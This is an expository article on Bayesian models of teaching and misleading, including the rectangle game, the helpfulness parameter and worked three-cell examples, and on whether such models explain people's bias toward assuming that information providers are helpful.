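# Does a Bayesian model of social learning explain why people assume that information providers are helpful?

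## What the helpful bias is and what a Bayesian explanation would be

People learn much of what they know from examples that somebody else picked out for them. To learn from these examples, they have to assume something about why that person picked them. The helpful bias is the tendency to draw inferences as if the provider (the person or process that selects the clues) were helpful when the provider is not. Psychologists measure the bias against a Bayesian model of teaching, which uses probability theory to calculate what an ideal learner would conclude from clues picked for a given purpose. It is harder to show that the model also explains the bias, because that would mean showing that a sensible learner would have it too.

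Much of the evidence comes from a guessing game that *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) calls the rectangle game. A rectangle is hidden on a board of 10 by 10 cells. The provider knows which cells it covers and marks cells for you, green if they are inside the rectangle and red if they are outside. You have two green marks, at row 4, column 4 and row 6, column 5, and you have to draw the rectangle.

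There are 480 rectangles that contain both marks. The smallest covers six cells, with the marks at opposite corners, and the average covers 39.

If the provider wants you to get it right, the small rectangle is the best guess. A helper with a big rectangle in mind would have put the marks far apart, at its corners, to show you its extent quickly. That reasoning does not apply if a computer picked the cells at random and somebody then coloured them truthfully. In that case, the marks rule out every rectangle that misses one of them, and the remaining 480 are equally probable unless you expected some rectangles more than others to begin with.

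Now suppose the provider wants you to fail but cannot lie, so the marks must be inside the rectangle but can be anywhere in it. A misleading provider thinks you are trusting and puts two marks close together inside a large rectangle, so that you draw a small one. If you see through this, you should draw a large one. An uninformative provider also wants you to fail but knows that you are suspicious, and so gives true clues that reveal little. Neither a small nor a large guess is safe against this provider.

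Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026), in *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, found that people interpreted a helpful provider's clues much as the ideal learner would. The finding that needs explaining is that when the provider picked clues at random or tried to mislead, people still interpreted them partly as if the provider were helpful, even after explicit feedback.

The helpful bias is defined by the guesses people make. The same participants usually recognised unhelpful providers, so a learner can show the bias without believing that the provider is helpful. An earlier preprint of *When a helpful bias is unhelpful* is suitably careful in saying that people who saw random clues often behaved "in line with someone with a helpful assumption".

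### Bayesian inference in a small example

Bayesian inference is a rule for revising degrees of belief when evidence comes in. *A tutorial introduction to Bayesian models of cognitive development* (Perfors, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2011) explains it with the example of a friend, Sally, who is coughing. It considers three hypotheses about why she is coughing: a cold, lung cancer or heartburn. Each hypothesis has a prior, which is how probable you think it is before you hear the cough, and a likelihood, which is how probable the cough would be if the hypothesis were true. Multiplying the two for each hypothesis, then dividing by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 1, gives the posterior, which is how probable you should think the hypothesis is after hearing the cough.

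| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of a cough | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Lung cancer | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Heartburn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Cancer accounts for the cough slightly better than a cold does, but it is rare. Heartburn is common but seldom makes anyone cough. A cold is the most probable of the three because it is both fairly common and fairly likely to cause a cough. If you also knew that Sally had smoked heavily for forty years, you would raise the prior for cancer, and its posterior would rise too.

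The likelihood depends on how the evidence reached you. Perfors and colleagues ask the reader to imagine that 80% of the people nearby are coughing. On a bus, that suggests a new virus. In a doctor's waiting room, it suggests almost nothing, because people go there when they are ill. A learner's belief about how the evidence was selected is called a sampling assumption.

Ransom (2019), in *What lies behind the data?*, distinguishes two effects of the likelihood. First, it eliminates hypotheses that the evidence contradicts. A 10-by-10 board has 3,025 possible rectangles, and the two green marks reduce these to 480 whoever placed them, as long as that person doesn't lie. Second, it weights the remaining hypotheses by how strongly the evidence supports each, and the sampling assumption matters a great deal for this weighting.

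### Weak, strong and pedagogical sampling

Under weak sampling, somebody picks clues at random from all cases and then labels them truthfully. Shafto and colleagues give the example of a speaker who has the concept "cat" in mind, picks a random object in the room, such as a desk, and tells you that it is not a cat. You learn that desks are not cats and very little else. In the rectangle game, each cell has the same 1 in 100 chance of being marked whichever rectangle is the true one, so the marks rule out rectangles that don't fit them but don't change the relative probabilities of the rest. With equal priors, the six-cell rectangle has a posterior of 1 in 480, about 0.2%. Two more green marks inside the same six cells would not change this.

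Under strong sampling, somebody picks clues at random from the true examples of the concept, as when a speaker picks a random cat and calls it a cat. This favours small hypotheses, an effect psychologists call the size principle. If the true rectangle on the board has six cells, each has a 1 in 6 chance of being picked; if it has sixty, the chance is 1 in 60. Two independent marks are therefore a hundred times more probable under the six-cell rectangle than under the sixty-cell one. Applied to all 480 candidates, this calculation raises the probability of the smallest from 0.2% to about 4%. Two more green marks within the same six cells raise it to about 22%, because four random picks from a large rectangle would be unlikely to all land in one small corner of it.

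People do seem to consider how examples were chosen. Perfors and colleagues describe word-learning studies by Xu and Tenenbaum, in which adults and young children saw labelled examples of an invented word such as "fep". After one example, they extended the word to other kinds of thing. After three similar examples, they mostly limited it to the narrowest category that fitted. But their inferences changed when they thought that another learner had picked the objects to ask about, so that the examples no longer came from the concept itself. If they had simply matched new objects to old ones, without considering where the examples came from, they would have had no reason to answer differently.

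Researchers often use strong sampling as a rough stand-in for a helpful person. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2023) point out in *Inferring the truth from deception* that a real helper sometimes gives an example from outside the category, for instance by telling a child that whales are not fish, and would sooner teach the word "bird" with a robin than with an emu. Strong sampling does neither, because it picks at random from the true cases.

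Pedagogical sampling models a helpful provider, who picks clues to raise the learner's belief in the true hypothesis. Any cell in the small rectangle is a true clue, but marking two opposite corners is far more useful than marking two neighbours in the middle, because it rules out more alternatives. A learner who knows the provider chooses this way can conclude more from the same marks. In the idealised case that Shafto and colleagues describe, a learner who expects marks at opposite corners can infer only the tightest rectangle around them, so its probability rises from 4% under strong sampling to near certainty.

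The best clues for the provider to pick depend on what the learner will infer from them, and what the learner should infer depends on which clues the provider would pick. The corner solution is stable because each side's expectation justifies the other's: a learner who expects corners draws tightly, and a teacher who expects a tight drawing uses the corners. Reasoning about what the other person thinks you think, and so on, is called recursion, and a pair of linked equations describes where it settles. The equations represent the provider's aim with one number, the helpfulness parameter α, which is above 0 for a provider who helps, 0 for one who picks at random and below 0 for one who hinders. They give the ideal learner's guess for each kind of provider.

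### What "normative" means

Psychologists call the model normative because it gives the conclusion that a learner with given beliefs should reach. It doesn't require people to multiply probabilities in their heads. Rescorla, in *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, notes that the Bayesian approach began as a theory of how people should operate and that cognitive scientists only later used it to describe how minds work. Shafto and colleagues treat the model as a reference point for studying human learning, useful even where people only approximate it, and they stress that a mind could reach the corner solution without explicit recursion.

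The words "with given beliefs" matter most, because Bayes' rule takes a learner from a prior and a sampling assumption to a posterior but barely constrains which prior to start from. When people's guesses differ from the model's, they may have reasoned badly from the beliefs the modeller ascribed to them, or reasoned well from other beliefs.

In the rectangle game, participants' prior expectations about size could produce results that look just like a helpful bias. Alister and colleagues gave the ideal learner in their 2023 simulations a flat prior, meaning that it considered every rectangle equally probable before the first clue. Real participants may have expected smallish rectangles. If so, they would draw small rectangles even for a random provider, without assuming that anyone was being helpful.

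A Bayesian explanation of the bias would have to name beliefs that a learner could sensibly hold and show that Bayes' rule leads from those beliefs to the guesses people make. It would also need evidence for the beliefs apart from the guesses themselves. Ransom points out that researchers can use Bayesian models descriptively, to capture the prior biases and sampling assumptions people bring with them. This is legitimate, but a modeller with enough freedom in choosing priors can fit almost any behaviour, and then calling the behaviour rational adds little. Alister and colleagues suggest one remedy, which is to ask people to guess the rectangle before they see any clues.

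### Three questions that are easily confused

A single tightly drawn rectangle can be relevant to three different questions, and people sometimes mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

Experimenters can test fairly directly whether people's inferences match the model when they are told the provider's aim. Participants read a cover story about what the provider wants, and the modeller builds the same aim into the ideal learner's sampling assumption. Experimenters then measure how closely the participants' guesses fit the model's. A poor fit alone does not show why they differ. Participants may have doubted the story, expected small rectangles from the start, or believed the story but been unable to work out what followed from it.

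*Could a learner who is unsure of the provider's aim rationally assume that the provider is helpful?* This question is about ideal learners, so participants' guesses cannot settle it. The learner must treat the provider's aim as another hypothesis with its own prior, and judge both the provider and the rectangle from the same few marks. *Epistemic trust*, by Shafto, Eaves and colleagues, describes this double task for children, who must work out whom to trust while they learn about the world.

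There is a decent case for starting with the assumption that providers are helpful. Ransom observes that speakers could say anything but mostly follow shared norms of communication, and that listeners rely on those norms to fill in what a speaker leaves out. If most of the providers a person has met meant well, then experience supports a high prior on helpfulness. We would need to calculate how high that prior should be and how fast odd-looking clues should lower it.

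A Bayesian learner who is certain that the provider means to mislead gives the helpful reading no weight, however common helpful providers are elsewhere, so a presumption of help cannot explain mistakes by people who know the provider's aim. Yet in the 2023 experiments, most participants who had read the cover story identified the provider's intentions correctly and still avoided large rectangles. *Practicing deception does not make you better at handling it* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2024) reports that the difficulty persisted even when participants had first practised being the deceptive provider.

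These findings count against any explanation that rests on trust alone, but they don't refute it. Participants identified the provider by choosing one of four descriptions at the end of the game. Their choices show which description they found most likely, but not how sure they were. A learner who is only 60% confident that the provider is misleading should still give the small rectangle some probability.

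## The Bayesian model of teaching and misleading

The probability a learner should give the small rectangle depends on how often each kind of provider would have picked the same marks with a larger rectangle in mind. Shafto and colleagues calculate this for helpful providers with two linked equations, and later researchers have used the same equations for providers who hinder.

### The two equations

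Here h is a hypothesis and d is a clue. T(d | h) is the probability that the provider picks clue d when h is true, L(h | d) is the learner's posterior for h after seeing d, and P(h) is the prior.

> Provider: T(d | h) ∝ L(h | d)^α
>
> Learner: L(h | d) = T(d | h) × P(h) ÷ (the sum of T(d | h′) × P(h′) over all hypotheses h′)

In the first equation, the provider calculates the probability that the learner would assign to the truth after seeing each true clue, and raises it to the power α. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the provider then divides each result by the total over all the true clues to get probabilities that add up to 1. The second equation is Bayes' rule, with the provider's probability of choosing each clue as the likelihood.

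The helpfulness parameter α sets how strongly the provider wants to raise or lower the learner's belief in the truth. Suppose one clue would bring that belief to 0.8 and another to 0.4. A provider with α = 1 picks the first clue twice as often as the second, and one with α = 2 picks it four times as often. With α = 0 the provider picks both equally often, and with α = −1 picks the first half as often as the second. As α grows without limit, the probability of picking the best clue approaches 1. Shafto and colleagues kept α at 1 throughout. They preferred a provider who spreads choices over several good clues because always picking the best one only works if the provider knows exactly what the learner will infer.

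A provider with a positive α never lies, because a false clue would reduce the learner's belief in the truth to zero, and zero raised to a positive power is zero. With a negative α, the formula would make a lie infinitely attractive. Researchers who model unhelpful providers therefore require the provider to choose among true clues. Alister and colleagues included this rule in their 2023 cover stories by telling participants that the provider could not lie.

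### A block in a row of three cells

A board with three cells is small enough to do the calculation by hand. A block starts at cell 1 and covers one, two or three cells, and the learner considers the three lengths equally probable. The provider, who knows the length, opens one cell and says truthfully whether it is inside the block. If the learner hears that cell 2 is inside, length 1 is impossible, and the learner has to divide the probability between lengths 2 and 3.

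If the provider opens a cell at random, each cell has a 1 in 3 chance of being opened, whatever the length. The clue is then equally probable under length 2 and length 3, and each length has a posterior probability of 0.50. To predict what a helper would do, we also need the learner's posterior after each of the other clues, still assuming that the provider opens cells at random.

| Clue | Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 3 |
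|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 inside | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Cell 2 inside | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Cell 2 outside | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 3 inside | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cell 3 outside | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

A helper with α = 1 picks each true clue with probability proportional to the learner's resulting belief in the correct length. If the block has length 2, the true clues are "cell 1 inside", "cell 2 inside" and "cell 3 outside". They bring the learner's belief in length 2 to 1/3, 1/2 and 1/2, which add up to 4/3, so the helper picks them with probabilities 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8. If the block has length 3, the true clues are "cell 1 inside", "cell 2 inside" and "cell 3 inside". They bring the learner's belief in length 3 to 1/3, 1/2 and 1, which add up to 11/6, so the helper picks them with probabilities 2/11, 3/11 and 6/11.

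The helper therefore reveals cell 2 with probability 3/8 when the length is 2 and 3/11 when it is 3. The priors are equal and cancel, so a learner who knows this gives length 2 a probability of

> (3/8) ÷ (3/8 + 3/11) = 11/19, or about 0.58.

A helper with a block of length 3 would usually have used cell 3, which is a much better clue. A helper with a block of length 2 has no better clue than cell 2. The same reasoning leads a learner in the rectangle game to draw a tight rectangle around two marks.

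The helper can also choose clues for a learner who already expects help. By the same calculation as before, "cell 1 inside" leads that learner to give lengths 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 8/27, 11/27 and 8/27, and "cell 3 outside" leads the learner to give length 2 a probability of 11/19. If the length is 2, the helper's weights for revealing cells 1, 2 and 3 are now 11/27, 11/19 and 11/19, so the helper reveals cell 2 with probability 27/73, about 0.370. If the length is 3, the weights are 8/27, 8/19 and 1, and the probability is 216/881, about 0.245. After learning that cell 2 is inside, the learner's new posterior for length 2 is therefore 0.370 ÷ (0.370 + 0.245), or about 0.60.

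### Where the reasoning settles

Further rounds give 0.609 and 0.611, and the numbers stop changing at about 0.613. Repeating a calculation on its own output until the output stops changing is called fixed-point iteration. The final value solves both equations, and it is stable for the same reason as the corner solution in the rectangle game.

In some cases, the rounds bring the learner much closer to certainty. In *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) give an example with two hypotheses, where clue A fits both and clue B fits only the second. A learner who sees clue A and assumes it was chosen at random gives the first hypothesis a probability of 1/2. In later rounds this rises to 3/4, then 5/6, and approaches 1, because a helper with the second hypothesis in mind would have used clue B. Yang and colleagues proved that, when there are as many clues as hypotheses,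 a cooperating pair ends up communicating perfectly only if there is exactly one way to give every hypothesis a true clue of its own. In the row of three cells there are several ways, since any of three clues could stand for length 2. Cooperation still helps there, raising the average probability the learner gives the true length from 0.56 with random clues to 0.68 once the reasoning has settled.

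A larger α also changes the result that repeated rounds of reasoning approach. With α = 2, the probability of length 2 is 49/71 (about 0.69) after the first round, 0.82 after the second and 0.93 after the third, and it approaches 1 with further rounds. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, studied the same kind of recursion in the Rational Speech Act framework, a family of models in which speakers and listeners reason about each other's choice of words. They found that α = 1 is a critical point. In the simplest case, where every word fits every meaning at least slightly, the best solution is for the speaker to choose words at random when α is below 1 and to communicate perfectly when it is above 1. Studies of teaching usually set α = 1, so a small change in α could lead to quite different predictions after many rounds of reasoning.

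### Why there are several solutions

The equations usually have more than one solution, as Shafto and colleagues acknowledge. For example, in the row of three cells, the provider and learner could share a convention in which "cell 2 outside" stands for length 1, "cell 3 inside" stands for length 3, and the provider uses the other three clues only for length 2. A learner who knows the convention is certain that "cell 2 inside" means length 2, and a provider who knows this has no reason to change, so both equations hold.

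The equations also hold under a convention in which the provider uses "cell 2 inside" and "cell 3 inside" for length 3, "cell 1 inside" for length 2, and the other two clues for length 1. Under this convention, the same clue means length 3 for certain. Neither convention involves a reasoning error, so a learner can't work out how to read the clue from the equations alone.

The starting distribution, which is how the provider is assumed to choose before anyone reasons about anyone else, determines which solution the rounds reach. Shafto and colleagues start from weak sampling when the provider can give examples from outside the concept, and from strong sampling when the provider cannot. Starting from random choice is sensible, since a learner would assume it about clues that nobody had picked on purpose, but it is still an assumption, and the predictions depend on it.

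When α = 1, the starting point still affects the solution after many rounds because certain ratios never change. One is the odds of length 2 against length 3 after "cell 2 inside", divided by the same odds after "cell 1 inside". With random choice, both odds are 1 to 1, so the ratio is 1. When the provider and the learner turn their numbers into probabilities, they multiply or divide each whole row or column of the table by a single factor, and these factors cancel out of the ratio. Only the exponent can change the ratio, by raising it to the power α each round, and with α = 1 this has no effect. In the settled solution, the odds are about 1.58 to 1 after either clue, so the ratio is still 1. If the starting distribution had a ratio of 2, the settled solution would too.

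Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, call quantities of this kind cross ratios. They proved that, with equal numbers of clues and hypotheses, two starting points lead to the same solution exactly when their cross ratios agree. They also proved that the rounds always converge when α = 1 and the priors are equal, for any finite set of clues and hypotheses. In that case, a modeller of helpful providers will always get a solution and needs only to justify the starting point.

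### Providers who hinder

*Reasoning in teaching and misleading situations* (Warner, Stoess and Shafto, 2011) extended the equations to unhelpful providers by setting α to −1, so that the provider prefers clues that leave the learner with little belief in the truth.

Suppose that such a provider expects the learner to assume random clues. With α = −1, the weight of each clue is 1 divided by the learner's belief in the truth. For a block of length 2, the beliefs 1/3, 1/2 and 1/2 become weights of 3, 2 and 2, and the provider reveals cell 2 with probability 2/7. For a block of length 3, the beliefs 1/3, 1/2 and 1 become 3, 2 and 1, and the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. A learner who knows what the provider is up to gives length 3 a probability of

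> (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 2/7) = 7/13, or about 0.54.

The evidence now supports the opposite conclusion. When the block has length 3, a hindering provider avoids cell 3, which would reveal the answer, and therefore opens cells 1 and 2 more often. With a block of length 2, no clue reveals the answer, so the provider has less to avoid.

A misleading provider expects the learner to be trusting, so the calculation uses the beliefs of a learner who assumes the provider is helpful. For length 2 these are 11/27, 11/19 and 11/19, and the provider reveals cell 2 with probability 19/65, about 0.292. For length 3 they are 8/27, 8/19 and 1, and the provider reveals cell 2 with probability 19/54, about 0.352. A learner who knows the provider is misleading therefore gives length 3 a probability of 65/119, about 0.55, after seeing cell 2.

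An uninformative provider expects the learner to be suspicious already, so the provider picks clues that are unhelpful given the suspicious learner's beliefs, in which "cell 2 inside" makes length 3 the better guess. The provider reveals cell 2 with probability 119/422 (about 0.282) when the length is 2 and 119/368 (about 0.323) when it is 3. A learner who knows this and sees cell 2 revealed gives length 3 a probability of 211/395, about 0.53.

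| What the learner knows about the provider | Length 2 | Length 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Helps, one round of reasoning | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Helps, reasoning has settled | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Hinders, expects the learner to assume random clues | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Misleading: hinders, expects a trusting learner | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Uninformative: hinders, expects a suspicious learner | 0.47 | 0.53 |

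The misleading and uninformative providers have the same α and differ only in what they think the learner believes about them. In a row of three cells they behave almost identically, because "cell 1 inside", which rules out nothing, suits both. They need more cells to behave differently.

*A cognitive analysis of deception without lying* (Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues, 2017) describes a man who comes home from Las Vegas having won $2,000 at poker and lost $500 on the slot machines and $4,000 at blackjack. His wife asks whether he gambled. "I won $2000 playing Poker" is true and would lead a trusting wife to think that he came out ahead. "There were a lot of people gambling" is also true but tells her almost nothing. The first answer helps him more if she trusts him but hurts him more if she doesn't, because it confirms that he gambled. Similarly, in the paper's model, a sender who wants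 to conceal the truth is more likely to choose the misleading message when the receiver is trusting, and less likely to choose it the more false possibilities it rules out.

### Whether the reasoning settles when α is negative

The table stops after a few rounds, and it is not clear that the rounds would settle if it continued. The proofs that they settle cover cooperation. Zaslavsky and colleagues prove their result for α of 0 or more by finding a score that never falls. The score is the spread of the speaker's choices plus α times a measure of how well the listener recovers the meaning. The speaker's step raises the score, and so does the listener's, because Bayes' rule makes the listener as accurate as possible. Since the score has an upper limit, it must level off.

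This argument fails when α is negative. Bayes' rule still makes the learner more accurate, but accuracy now lowers the score, so the provider's step raises the score and the learner's step lowers it. Whether the two steps balance depends on the case.

In the row of three cells, starting from random choice, the probability of length 3 is 0.538 after one round and then stays at about 0.535. But whether the probabilities settle depends on the starting distribution, because each round raises the cross ratio to the power α. With α = −1, each round inverts the ratio, so a ratio of 1 stays at 1, while a ratio of 2 alternates between 1/2 and 2 indefinitely.

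For example, suppose the starting provider picks at random for lengths 1 and 2 but, with a block of length 3, opens cell 2 half the time and each of the other cells a quarter of the time. The cross ratio is then 1/2. A learner who takes this at face value gives length 3 a probability of 0.60 after "cell 2 inside". Allowing for one round of hindering lowers the probability to about 0.43, a second round raises it to about 0.64, and it keeps alternating between those two values. The two equations still have a solution, at 0.535, but the rounds never reach it from this starting point. When α is between −1 and 0, the ratio gets closer to 1 with each round, and when α is below −1, it gets further away.

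A learner second-guessing an opponent might reason, "He expects me to doubt him, so he will tell me something plain, so I should believe it, but he will expect that too." Each step can reverse the one before, so the learner's best guess depends on where the reasoning stops.

Researchers who model misleading have mostly handled the recursive reasoning between sender and receiver by specifying where it stops. Warner and colleagues are the exception. They propose fixed-point iteration for misleading as well as teaching, and don't discuss whether it converges. Their game avoids the worst of the problem by starting from random sampling, with every hypothesis equally probable. Ransom and colleagues instead define a small set of receivers. A trusting receiver thinks that the sender is either helpful (α = 1) or careless (α = 0). An untrusting receiver thinks that the sender is trying to conceal the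 truth (α = −1) and wrongly thinks the receiver trusts him. A suspicious receiver is unsure whether to be trusting or untrusting. In their 2023 paper, Alister and colleagues distinguish their two unhelpful providers by what each thinks the learner assumes, which in effect also sets a depth of reasoning.

Stopping the chain seems reasonable, since real people presumably don't follow it very far. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that one round fitted people's answers best in a cooperative word game. But stopping it makes an ideal learner's response to an unhelpful provider less well defined than the response to a helpful one. The experimenter has to specify both what the provider wants and what the provider believes about the learner, and a participant who assumes one step more or fewer can reach a different answer while applying Bayes' rule correctly.

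### From three cells to rectangles

Shafto and colleagues run the same calculation for rectangles on a 6-by-6 grid, with 196 possible rectangles and 5,040 possible pairs of labelled marks. A helper again puts green marks near opposite corners, because the learner draws tightly around them, and puts red marks just outside the edge to show roughly where the rectangle ends.

If the provider picks cells at random, all rectangles that fit the marks are equally probable, but some sizes are more probable than others because more rectangles have them. Only one of the 480 rectangles that fit the two marks on the 10-by-10 board has six cells, so a learner who draws it is choosing the least probable size.

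If the provider is misleading, the learner should draw a larger rectangle, because such a provider avoids marks that are far apart, just as the provider with a block of length 3 avoids cell 3. A red mark also no longer indicates where the edge is and shows only that one cell is outside the rectangle.

After the third clue from an uninformative provider, the simulated learner in Alister and colleagues' 2023 paper divides its guesses between small and large rectangles, with rather more large ones. Alister and colleagues explain that a provider who thinks the learner is suspicious may choose marks close to the true outline, because a suspicious learner won't draw tightly around them anyway. At some points in the game, the best guesses against an uninformative provider look much like those against a helpful one, so a small rectangle is weaker evidence of a helpful bias when the provider is uninformative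 than when the provider is misleading or picks at random.

The same logic applies to the boat game by Warner and colleagues. A boat fills one, two or three of three windows, all six arrangements are equally likely, and the provider opens two windows. When you see boat on the left and in the middle, the right-hand window hides water if the boat is medium and boat if it is large. These are equally likely if the provider opened windows at random. After one round of reasoning about a helper, the probability that the right-hand window hides boat is 3/7, about 0.43, because a helper would tend to show you both ends of a large boat. For a provider who hinders, it is 6/11, about 0.55.

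With α at 1 or −1 and only one clue, even an ideal learner who knows exactly what the provider wants moves less than ten percentage points from 0.50 after one round, in both the boats and the row of cells. The provider's aim can matter more with larger boards and several marks, so clear differences between conditions are easier to find there.

### What the model assumes

The value of α matters only if the provider knows the truth. A provider who doesn't know the length of the block can't pick different cells for different lengths, so the learner should treat a well-meaning but ignorant provider much like a random one.

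The provider and the learner must also consider the same hypotheses. If the learner thinks that blocks never have three cells, "cell 2 inside" will make them certain that the length is 2, and no clue could make them believe it is 3. This assumption is fairly safe in the experiments, where participants see the board and know what shapes are possible, but much less safe for a child learning what a word means.

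The provider also needs to know the learner's prior to predict what the learner will infer. Warner and colleagues avoided this problem by telling both players that all the boats were equally likely. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, call these shared beliefs common ground and accept that no two people will share them exactly. They proved that when the two sides cooperate, small mismatches change the settled solution only slightly. They also found that models which stop after one or two rounds, as most do, are much more sensitive to mistakes about the other person. Their proof concerns cooperation, and relying on it for misleading would be risky because the settled solution may be unreachable there.

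The learner must know α too, although a Bayesian learner can also treat it as unknown and infer it from the clues.

The prior is probably the most worrying assumption in the explanation of the helpful bias. Suppose a learner expects short blocks and gives lengths 1, 2 and 3 priors of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If the provider picks at random, "cell 2 inside" leaves length 2 with a probability of 0.67, twice that of length 3. This is a stronger preference for the shorter block than a learner with a flat prior has after any number of rounds of reasoning about a helper with α = 1.

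Suppose that this learner faces a provider with α = −1, who knows the prior and expects the learner to assume random clues. For length 2, the learner's beliefs in the truth after each of the three clues would be 1/3, 2/3 and 2/5. These give weights of 3, 1.5 and 2.5, so the provider reveals cell 2 with probability 3/14. For length 3, the beliefs are 1/6, 1/3 and 1 and the weights are 6, 3 and 1, so the provider reveals cell 2 with probability 3/10. Multiplying by the priors gives 1/14 for length 2 and 1/20 for length 3, so the learner gives length 2 a probability of 10/17, about 0.59.

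That is slightly more than the 0.58 that a learner with a flat prior gives the short block after one round of reasoning about a helper. The learner understands that the provider is hostile and correctly allows for this, but still prefers the short block. An experimenter who assumed a flat prior would record this preference as a bias toward assuming that providers are helpful.

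## How a Bayesian learner would judge whether a provider is helpful

So far, the learner in the three-cell game has known what the provider wants. People usually have to work that out, and often their only evidence is the clues themselves. Bayes' rule can deal with this if each hypothesis is a pair, made up of a possible fact and a possible kind of provider. Writing i for the kind of provider, the rule is

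> P(h, i | d) ∝ T(d | h, i) × P(h) × P(i)

Here T(d | h, i) is the probability that a provider of kind i would pick clue d if h were true. The learner's belief that the provider is a helper is the sum of the posterior over all pairs that include a helper, and the belief that the length is 2 is the sum over all pairs that include length 2.

### An unknown provider and a row of three cells

Suppose that, before the first clue, the learner thinks the provider has a 0.80 probability of being a helper (α = 1), a 0.10 probability of picking at random, and a 0.10 probability of being a hinderer (α = −1). The helper and the hinderer each reason for one round, so both expect the learner to treat the clues as random.

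The learner doesn't know the length either, so the probability of getting a clue from each provider is an average over the three lengths.

| Provider | "Cell 1 inside" | "Cell 2 inside" | "Cell 3 inside" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | 0.205 | 0.216 | 0.182 |
| Random | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.111 |
| Hinderer | 0.476 | 0.206 | 0.056 |

All three providers reveal that cell 2 is inside about equally often, so this clue leaves belief in a helper at 0.80. "Cell 1 inside" is true of every block, so it rules nothing out, and a hinderer picks it more than twice as often as a helper. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.164 for the helper, 0.033 for the random provider and 0.048 for the hinderer, so belief in a helper falls to 0.67. "Cell 3 inside" settles the length and raises belief in a helper to 0.90.

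Doubt about the provider also weakens what the learner concludes about the block. After "cell 2 inside", this learner gives length 2 a probability of 0.56, compared with 0.58 for a learner who is certain that the provider is a helper. A learner who considers a helper and a hinderer equally likely gives it about 0.52, because a helper opens cell 2 more often when the length is 2, a hinderer opens it more often when the length is 3, and the two tendencies nearly cancel. This is close to the 0.50 that would be right for random clues, even though the learner is sure that the clues are not random. So when people respond to a provider as if the clues were random, they may simply not know whether the provider is helping or hindering.

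### Finding out the truth

Suppose the same provider plays several rounds with a new block each time, and the learner finds out its length after each round. The provider opens only cell 1 in every round, and every block has length 3. In each round, a helper would have opened cell 1 with probability 2/11, a random provider with probability 1/3, and a hinderer with probability 1/2.

| Rounds played | Helper | Random | Hinderer |
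|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.59 |

Learning the lengths explains only part of the fall in the learner's belief in a helper, because "cell 1 inside" is a poor clue whatever the length. A learner who never found out the lengths would still have lowered this belief to 0.32 after three rounds.

Finding out the truth matters more when the clues look helpful. After three rounds of "cell 2 inside", the learner's belief that the provider is a helper is 0.80 if the learner never finds out the lengths of the blocks. It rises to 0.87 if all three blocks turn out to have length 2, and falls to 0.69 if they all turn out to have length 3. Similarly, a learner who gets two close marks from a misleading provider in the rectangle game needs to see the large rectangle to recognise that the marks were misleading.

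Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanisms of mistrust* that a learner needs some feedback or outside knowledge to learn how good a source is. They simulated an ideal learner judging imaginary news stations, some of which tended to endorse the wrong policy. The learner did almost as well with a noisy report of the truth after each trial as with the truth itself. Imperfect feedback therefore gives an ideal learner little excuse to keep trusting a bad source.

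A learner who doesn't know the truth can still judge providers partly by whether they agree. Eaves and Shafto (2016), in *Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust*, give an example in which three people each point to one of three objects. If they know the answer and want to help, they always agree. If they point at random, the chance that all three agree is one in nine, and the chance that they do so four times in a row is one in 6,561. Agreement is much weaker evidence that providers aren't deliberately lying. With only two objects, three liars who knew the answer would always agree, because they would all point to the wrong object.

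### How long a strong prior should last

A learner who starts with a probability of 0.99 for a helper, and splits the rest equally between the other two, still gives a helper a probability of about 0.88 after the same three rounds of "cell 1 inside" with length 3. An observer would see the learner keep trusting a provider after three useless clues, even though the learner had applied Bayes' rule correctly.

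But each such round multiplies the odds that the provider is a hinderer rather than a helper by 11/4, so a hinderer becomes more probable after the sixth round. Making the initial odds on a helper ten times higher delays this by only two or three rounds. A strong prior can therefore explain trust that persists through many rounds of clear evidence only if it is extreme.

Experience might justify a fairly strong prior that providers are helpful. *Unnatural pedagogy* (Eaves, 2014) uses computational models to argue that infants see enough evidence early on to learn that people choose examples in order to teach. But once a learner has evidence about a particular provider, experience of people in general is a poor guide to that provider.

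These calculations also assume that a provider is always of the same kind. If people help on some occasions and hinder on others, the learner has to estimate how often a given person helps, and the evidence changes the learner's judgment more gradually.

### Models that infer knowledge and intent together

In *Epistemic trust* (2012), Shafto and colleagues dealt with this more realistic case by modelling a child who hears somebody name an object and has to infer the object's real name, whether the speaker knows it, and whether the speaker is trying to help. A speaker who knows the name believes the right one, and a speaker who doesn't know it believes one of the possible names at random. The speaker then uses the provider's equation to choose what to say, with α fixed at 1 to raise the child's belief in whatever the speaker believes, or at −1 to lower it. The speaker's own belief may be false.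 Unlike the providers in the rectangle game, these speakers can lie.

A speaker may give a wrong answer out of ignorance or bad intent. Eaves and Shafto use a simpler version with four possible names, in which helpers always say what they believe and hinderers never do. A speaker who doesn't know the names is right a quarter of the time, whether helping or hindering, and so is wrong four times in a row with probability 0.32. A hinderer who knows the names is always wrong. If these two speakers were equally probable to begin with, four straight errors would make the hinderer who knows the names about three times as probable as the speaker who doesn't.

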